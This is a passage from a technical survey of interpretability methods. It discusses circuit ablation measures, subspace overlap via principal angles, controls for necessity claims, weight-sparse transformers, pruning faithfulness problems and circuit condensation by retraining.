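An ablation can break a behaviour because it removes something that every task needs, or it can have little effect because the model uses different parts on different prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for both problems in five models with two to four billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying who receives a gift, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard school science questions.

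For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the model's components (attention heads and whole MLPs) by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear for at least half the prompts. They then did the same with individual MLP neurons. Their three measures are

- reuse, the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit
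- necessity, the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of a random set of the same size and mix of component types, divided by the intact accuracy
- the specificity gap, the loss from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

For example, if an intact model scores 90%, ablating a random set lowers the score to 80%, and ablating the circuit lowers it to 35%, the necessity is (0.80 − 0.35)/0.90, or 0.5. The study ranked components and neurons with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG averages gradients between two inputs, as Marks and colleagues do for latents, while RelP replaces the gradients with other rules for passing relevance back through the network.

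| Unit and ranking method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The component circuits recur across prompts but are hardly specific to their task, since ablating another task's circuit usually does about as much damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits share 17 components, and 14 of these are whole MLPs, which probably do general processing. Neuron circuits are much more specific but include only a small part of what any single prompt relies on. Setting ablated units to their mean instead of zero gave similar results.

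SAE latents behaved much like neurons in Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tested them. Average reuse was 17.3% for latents and 9.4% for neurons, with addition accounting for most of the difference. The specificity gaps were similar, at 28.3% of intact accuracy for latents and 29.7% for neurons. The latent circuits averaged 226 latents, about a tenth of the 2,242 neurons in the average neuron circuit. However, ablating latents left the SAE's error term in place, and at one layer the dictionary left 53% of the variance unexplained, so the necessity of the latent circuits may be underestimated.

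The gift task shows that a circuit shared across prompts can omit latents the behaviour depends on. Ablating the 256 latents that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top latents instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which cut its probability by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between prompts.

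Searching for one subspace across a whole set of prompts always returns a shared subspace, even if some prompts depend on it more than others. Researchers can check for this by reporting the ablation's effect for each prompt or group of prompts, not only the average. Removing a subspace can also have off-target effects. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* that projecting out one category's low-rank subspace often affected other categories about as much as its own.

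### Several subspaces can pass the same test

Suppose again that the state is (y, y) and the model answers with the sign of the sum. If we keep only the component along a unit vector (a, b) and set the rest to zero, the coordinates of the new state sum to y(a + b)². This has the same sign as y unless (a, b) is ±(1, −1)/√2. Infinitely many rank-1 subspaces are therefore each sufficient on their own, including pairs that are perpendicular to each other.

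If the test requires the sum itself to stay at 2y, only (1, 1)/√2 passes. It is also the only direction whose ablation reduces the sum to zero. Measuring the output strictly instead of by accuracy therefore leaves fewer candidates, and so does adding a test for necessity. Even both tests together may leave more than one, because two perpendicular directions passed both in the three-coordinate network with a dormant pathway.

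Li and Subramani report something similar for circuits in trained models. The neuron circuits from their two ranking methods were about equally necessary, but their average overlap for the same task was only 0.16 (the number of shared units divided by the number in either circuit). For components it was 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The ranking method therefore affected which components appeared in a circuit more than the task did.

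Counting shared units can understate the agreement, because different neurons may write to similar directions. Principal angles avoid this problem for subspaces of the residual stream. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace. If the columns of A form an orthonormal basis for one subspace and the columns of B form one for the other, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of AᵀB.

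For example, the xy-plane and the xz-plane in three dimensions share the x-axis, so the cosines of their principal angles are 1 and 0, and the average squared cosine is 0.5. For two random subspaces of rank k in d dimensions, the expected average is k/d. This is 2/3 for planes in three dimensions, so an overlap of 0.5 is below chance, but for small subspaces of the residual stream, chance overlap is close to zero. Feucht and colleagues average the cosines without squaring them and compare the result with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces. They studied arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B and found that subspaces for the answers to different tasks overlapped far more than chance around layers 16 to 20. But as Nadaf points out, high overlap is not evidence that a subspace affects behaviour.

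The same measure can test whether a minimal subspace is unique. A researcher would repeat the search from several random starting points, keep the subspaces that pass, and compare each pair. If all the cosines are close to 1, the searches found nearly the same subspace. If two rank-2 subspaces have cosines of 0.98 and 0.03, they share one direction and differ in the other. The shared direction may be enough by itself, which another retention test can check. If all the cosines are near chance, none of the subspaces is the only possible carrier.

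Agreement between seeds is still limited evidence, because every run uses the same prompts and objective and may share the same bias. A more demanding check is to repeat the search using only directions perpendicular to the first subspace. If that search also succeeds, the researcher can ablate the two subspaces separately and then together. A behaviour that survives either ablation alone but fails when both subspaces are ablated has at least two carriers at that layer.

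Held-out tasks can separate subspaces that perform equally well on the training prompts. One subspace may fail on new wording, while ablating another may damage unrelated tasks because it includes directions those tasks depend on. Some candidates may still perform equally well on these tests. Guda also rotated a third group of components, perpendicular to the first two, and the effects on the continuations were statistically indistinguishable from those of rotating the second. Two interventions can therefore cause similar damage while affecting different directions.

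### Controls for a necessity claim

The first control is to ablate many random subspaces of the same rank at the same layer. In one test, Jiang used 500 random directions and calculated the p-value as (n + 1)/501, where n is the number that did at least as much damage as the tested direction. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. Where possible, the random subspaces should also match the tested one in variance. For single directions, Jiang drew 10,000 candidates and kept the 200 closest in variance. Comparisons between models or layers should ablate the same number of directions.

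Training a new linear probe on the ablated states takes little work and shows whether the variable can still be decoded. If it can't, the claim about the subspace can be extended to the variable, but only for information that linear probes can detect.

Off-target tasks show whether an ablation has damaged something general, but only if the intact model does them well. Gemma 2 2B, for example, got about 51% of held-out Boolean questions right, where guessing gives 50%, so an ablation had almost no above-chance accuracy to remove. Li and Subramani therefore report losses as a percentage of intact accuracy when they compare latents and neurons. Some off-target tasks should share the target task's answer format, as most of Kean and Boix-Adsera's do.

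Finally, researchers should test the ablation on new prompts, with the subspace fixed in advance. Jiang found directions using strings of 40 symbols, then deleted them while the model processed strings of up to 120, measuring damage relative to the intact model's accuracy at each length. For language tasks, new sentence templates are a harder test than new names. If the damage disappears with new templates, the researcher has shown only that the subspace is necessary for the original ones.

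## Can a model be trained so that small parts are easier to isolate?

The methods so far don't change the model's weights. If a model spreads a behaviour over hundreds of components, even a perfect search returns hundreds. Researchers can change the model instead, either by training a new one whose components have few connections or by retraining an existing one until a chosen behaviour runs through fewer components. Both approaches give much smaller circuits, but the original model may not work the same way as the new or retrained one.

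### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while holding nearly all of their weights at zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Weights at zero still received updates, so they could become nonzero again if an update was large enough.

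Limiting the number of nonzero weights gives individual coordinates of the residual stream a meaning they don't necessarily have in an ordinary model. An ordinary model would work equally well with its stream rotated, but most rotations of a sparse model's stream would break the limit. For example, a 45-degree rotation would change a neuron's weights on two coordinates from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), doubling the number of nonzero weights. Reading a feature spread over many coordinates takes many weights, so training favours placing each feature on only a few coordinates. Gao and colleagues call each coordinate a residual channel.

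Weight sparsity also avoids interference weights, the large weights that can appear between features sharing a low-dimensional stream even if those features never interact on real text. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes the hope of identifying and removing these weights in dense models.

### Pruning to a fixed loss

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues learn a mask over nodes. A node is one MLP neuron, one attention channel (a single coordinate of a head's query, key or value), or one residual channel at the point where a block reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest MLP circuit, in which a neuron reads one channel and writes to one, has three nodes and two edges. The mask limits what each block takes from the stream and adds to it, but leaves the stream itself unmasked. The same channel can therefore count as several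 nodes in one circuit, so the number of nodes is not the rank of the subspace the circuit uses.

Each node has a trainable number between −1 and 1. The node stays if the number is positive, and otherwise the mask sets it to its mean over the training data. Since this on-off step has no useful gradient, training uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Each node is still either fully kept or fully masked throughout training, which avoids the gap between soft and rounded masks that affects some other methods. Training minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. Afterwards, the researchers search for the smallest number of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

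The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens. Within a task, the same mask applies to every prompt and token position. They retuned the pruning settings for each combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs.

### How a sparse model closes a string

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The opening mark shares a token with a bracket, either `("` or `('`, and two neurons in the first MLP turn that token's embedding into signals in two residual channels. Channel 985 is positive for both kinds of mark, while channel 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value.

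As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the last token always has a query of 4 and the nine tokens before it all have a key of 0.

| Token | Key, from channel 985 | Value, from channel 460 | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| `('` | 2 | −1 | 8 |
| any other token | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we leave out the usual scaling, the opening mark receives e⁸/(e⁸ + 9), or 99.7%, of the attention. The head's output is therefore about 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. The head writes this value to channel 83, which raises the score of the matching closing mark. Two coordinates of the stream carry all the necessary information about the string between the first MLP and the head, and one coordinate carries it after the head.

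Treating the query as constant is a reasonable simplification, though it isn't exactly constant. Fixing it at one value raised the model's loss on all its training data by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to this circuit, so someone could plausibly trace everything these components do on any text.

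A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. This method should fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 20 tokens average 0.1, but among 80 tokens they average 0.025, less than the 0.05 from a single bracket among 20. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and a stray opening bracket in a comment could cause it to close a flat list with two brackets. Correctly predicting the unpruned model's errors is much better evidence for a circuit than a low loss after pruning, because the pruning search did not optimise for such predictions.

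These were among three circuits the researchers chose for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of manual work. Circuits for harder tasks still had nodes with several functions.

### Circuit size, capability and compute

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

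Reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping that number fixed gives smaller circuits and a more capable model. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar capability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. The researchers therefore do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team writes that having to train a new model is a downside, but one they accept because the circuits are so clean.

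*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, studies single weights on the whole training distribution instead of circuits for chosen tasks. A language model wrote a short description of when a given weight matters, and the researchers checked it on held-out text. This verified descriptions for 17% to 35% of nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5% to 9% in two dense ones. Sparsity helps considerably, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no verified description.

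*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that the MLP neurons of ordinary models are already as sparse a basis as SAE latents. If so, some of the benefit may be available without retraining.

### Bridges to a dense model

To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with a bridge before each attention block and MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's state into the sparse model's state and a decoder that converts it back. A bridge resembles an SAE whose latents are the sparse transformer's residual channels.

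Part of the training loss measures how well each bridge predicts one model's states from the other's. Another part penalizes differences between the dense model's output and the output of hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other.

The researchers tested this on a four-layer dense model. They computed how much the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type differs between single and double quotes, then sent that difference through the bridge into the dense model. On a double-quoted prompt, the dense model's probability of a closing single quote rose steeply. A similar edit to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

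The experiment shows that the dense model's state has a direction that controls the type of quotation mark, but not that the dense model computes this with the same two steps, since many computations could write to or read from that direction. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also found that sparse and dense models tend to have high losses on the same tokens. The correlation between their losses was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different seeds. This similarity is indirect evidence that the mechanisms are also similar.

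### Small circuits that misdescribe their own model

A pruned circuit may misrepresent even the sparse model that contains it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some did on the third. Drori then found four problems.

- Pruning could solve a nonsensical task. After "when leo went to the woods," the right next word was "is", and after the same words about Rita it was "when". About 30 nodes reached over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she".
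- In one circuit, a head spread its attention evenly over all tokens, although in the full model it attended mainly to the name.
- Some nodes changed function. One told questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one.
- Many circuits failed on slightly different prompts. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori pruned on prompts where the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs found this shortcut. They gave the right word almost no probability when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model gave it 81% on average.

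Normalisation is one possible cause. Suppose the full model's final state has length 50 and a component of 10 towards the right answer. Rescaling the state to length 1 reduces that component to 0.2. If the pruned state has length 1 and a component of 0.5, rescaling leaves the component at 0.5. The circuit then favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, even though its component was only a twentieth as large before rescaling. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. The change improved their behaviour on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another, so normalisation is not the whole explanation.

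Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that setting them to their mean values might have been more faithful. A commenter on the post who had run similar experiments had generally found that using means gave smaller circuits. Another had seen the same problems when pruning other kinds of graph and attributed them to deletions whose effects cancel out. If two nodes contribute 5 and −5 to the answer, deleting both leaves it unchanged, so the circuit looks complete without them. The second commenter proposed letting an adversary restore whichever deleted nodes do the most harm. Restoring only one of these two would shift the answer by 5 and show that the circuit was incomplete.

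Drori criticizes the pruning algorithm but leaves open whether sparse training is promising. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter standard, under which a deleted node could take any value it has on training text. Their bracket circuit is better supported than most because it predicted errors of the unpruned model.

### Condensing one behaviour in an existing model

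*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) starts from an existing model and retrains it until one behaviour needs fewer connections. Each connection links a component that writes to the residual stream with a later one that reads from it. GPT-2 small has 157 writers (the token embedding, 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs) and 25 readers (the inputs to 12 attention blocks and 12 MLPs, plus the final scores). Joining every writer to every later reader gives 2,041 connections in GPT-2 small and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B.

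Because the stream is a sum, each connection can have its own gate. Reader r receives

x_r = Σ [z_wr a_w + (1 − z_wr) ã_w]

where the sum runs over all earlier writers w. The gate z_wr is 1 if the connection is open and 0 if it is closed. The writer's output is a_w on the original prompt and ã_w on a counterfactual prompt with the same form but a different right answer. A closed connection thus passes on a normal-looking value from the wrong prompt. Closing it affects only one reader, so a head can still send its real output to others.

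The weights change only through an adapter, a small trainable update to the weight matrices. In the models where Senthil Kumar measured its size, the adapter increased the parameter count by 0.9% to 1.9%. All gates are open at first, and each round has four steps.

1. Estimate the effect of closing each open connection, using averaged gradients.
2. Close the 30% with the smallest effects.
3. Train the adapter for up to 500 steps, so that the gated model's next-token probabilities match the original model's.
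4. Keep the cut if task accuracy stays within 5 percentage points of the full model's, both with the gates in place and with all of them open, and if perplexity on a mixed set of other prompts rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, restore the previous state and try a smaller cut.

Step 3 uses the original model's probabilities instead of the right answers because training on the answers could teach the adapter a new way to solve the task through the remaining connections.

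### How far circuits shrink

Senthil Kumar reduced the number of connections used for four behaviours in eight models: identifying who receives a gift, making verbs agree with their subjects, continuing a repeated sequence, and completing the description of a Python function. The table gives the median number of connections remaining across three runs.

| Model | All connections | Gift | Agreement | Repetition | Python |
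|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2,041 | 58 | 453 | 160 | 144 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3,537 | 12 | 125 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13,833 | 169 | 1,054 | 404 | 1,877 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20,329 | 10 | 314 | 91 | 697 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43,993 | 135 | 190 | 88 | 608 |

Condensed circuits were smaller than those the best published search found in the unmodified model in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. They were about 18 times smaller for gifts and repetition but only 2.7 times smaller for the Python task, where the limit on perplexity often stopped the process early. GPT-2's circuit for the Python task is only 44% accurate.

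These counts are not comparable to those of Gao and colleagues, because an edge in a weight-sparse circuit carries one number from one node to another, while a connection here carries the entire output of a head or MLP. The counts here also exclude everything that happens inside each component.

The controls are good evidence that retraining causes the reduction. The same search with frozen weights gave circuits 7.4 times as large on average, and training the adapter without closing any connections did not concentrate the behaviour. Gradual pruning was also essential for the smallest circuits. At 16 connections or fewer, median accuracy was 0.965 with the full procedure but 0.026 with a single cut to the same size, even with more training after the cut. Condensing one behaviour typically left the circuits for the other three at their original size.

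The adapter cannot do the tasks alone, since accuracy was no better than chance with every connection closed. Removing only the condensed circuit for the gift task lowered accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Removing the same number of random connections left it at 0.98.

Small circuits also allow exhaustive tests, since a circuit with 13 connections has only 8,192 subsets. Of the 19 circuits with 13 or fewer connections, 11 had no smaller subset that preserved the behaviour. In the worst of the others, 3 of the 12 connections were enough. Training the gates and the adapter together gave no valid circuit in 20 of the 32 combinations, but for GPT-2 on the gift task it found one with 5 connections, compared with 58 for the step-by-step procedure. The step-by-step procedure is therefore reliable but doesn't always find the smallest circuit.

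Other abilities declined more than one would expect from the 5% limit. Perplexity on Wikipedia text that the procedure never used rose by a median of 9%, and by about 70% in the worst case. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 points.

### What a condensed circuit reveals about the original

Suppose two heads each write the same quantity y to the stream, and a later component adds them to get 2y. Condensation could close one connection and double the weight on the other. The circuit would then be half the size and still output 2y on every input, matching the original model even in its errors. But the original used both heads, and removing the one that condensation kept would only have halved the original's output. Matching outputs therefore can't establish that the original model relies on the condensed circuit alone.

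Much of the evidence that condensed circuits describe the original model is that their outputs agree with it. They gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. They were also better than circuits of the same size from the original model at predicting which prompts it would get wrong, though larger circuits from the original model were often better still. But the adapter was trained to reproduce the original model's output, so some agreement is expected.

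The overlap between circuits is more informative. In the median case, the circuit found in the unmodified model contained all of the condensed circuit's connections, compared with 8% expected by chance. Condensation seems to keep connections that already mattered rather than build new ones. The comparison is not entirely independent, because both searches rank connections by the same kind of gradient estimate and condensation starts from the original weights. Senthil Kumar also cautions that a shared connection may do something different after the weights change.

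Earlier researchers had assigned roles to 26 of GPT-2's heads on the gift task, which allows a closer check. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of them among those 26. The circuit of similar accuracy in the unmodified model has 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. Condensation dropped three of the eight backup heads, which mainly take over when other heads fail. Someone who saw only the condensed circuit would therefore underestimate the model's redundancy.

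Senthil Kumar then swapped the signal that indicates to later heads which name to ignore. The answer changed as the published algorithm predicts in 93.0% of pairs in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the unmodified model. He presents the high score as support for the condensed circuit. The gap also suggests that retraining changed the computation, because researchers devised the algorithm for the unmodified model. In that model, some of the information probably takes other routes. When he cut the unmodified model's circuit down to the condensed circuit's size, its performance fell to chance in two of three runs.

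A connection in a condensed circuit is therefore a good candidate for one that matters in the original model, but a missing connection is little evidence that the original model doesn't use it. Researchers can test the candidates in the original model by ablating them or swapping the values they carry. If the original model also performs the task through those connections alone, retraining only helped researchers find them.

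Counterfactual replacement also limits the result, because the circuit only has to carry what differs between the two prompts. Gao and colleagues had rejected it for their own pruning. In one of their tasks, the two prompts of a pair share a variable name, so a circuit found this way would omit the part that copies the name. When Senthil Kumar instead replaced closed connections with mean values, the Python circuits he tested in two models failed completely, while one in a third model kept an accuracy of 0.92. Circuits from unmodified models were similarly sensitive to this change when a comparable share of their connections was closed.

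Florent Draye and colleagues (2025) retrain a model without choosing a behaviour in advance. According to Senthil Kumar's description, the retraining makes fewer token positions exchange information through attention, and they report task circuits up to 97 times smaller. Because the constraint applies to every task, it is less likely to tailor the model to one of them, but the circuits still belong to the retrained model, not the original.
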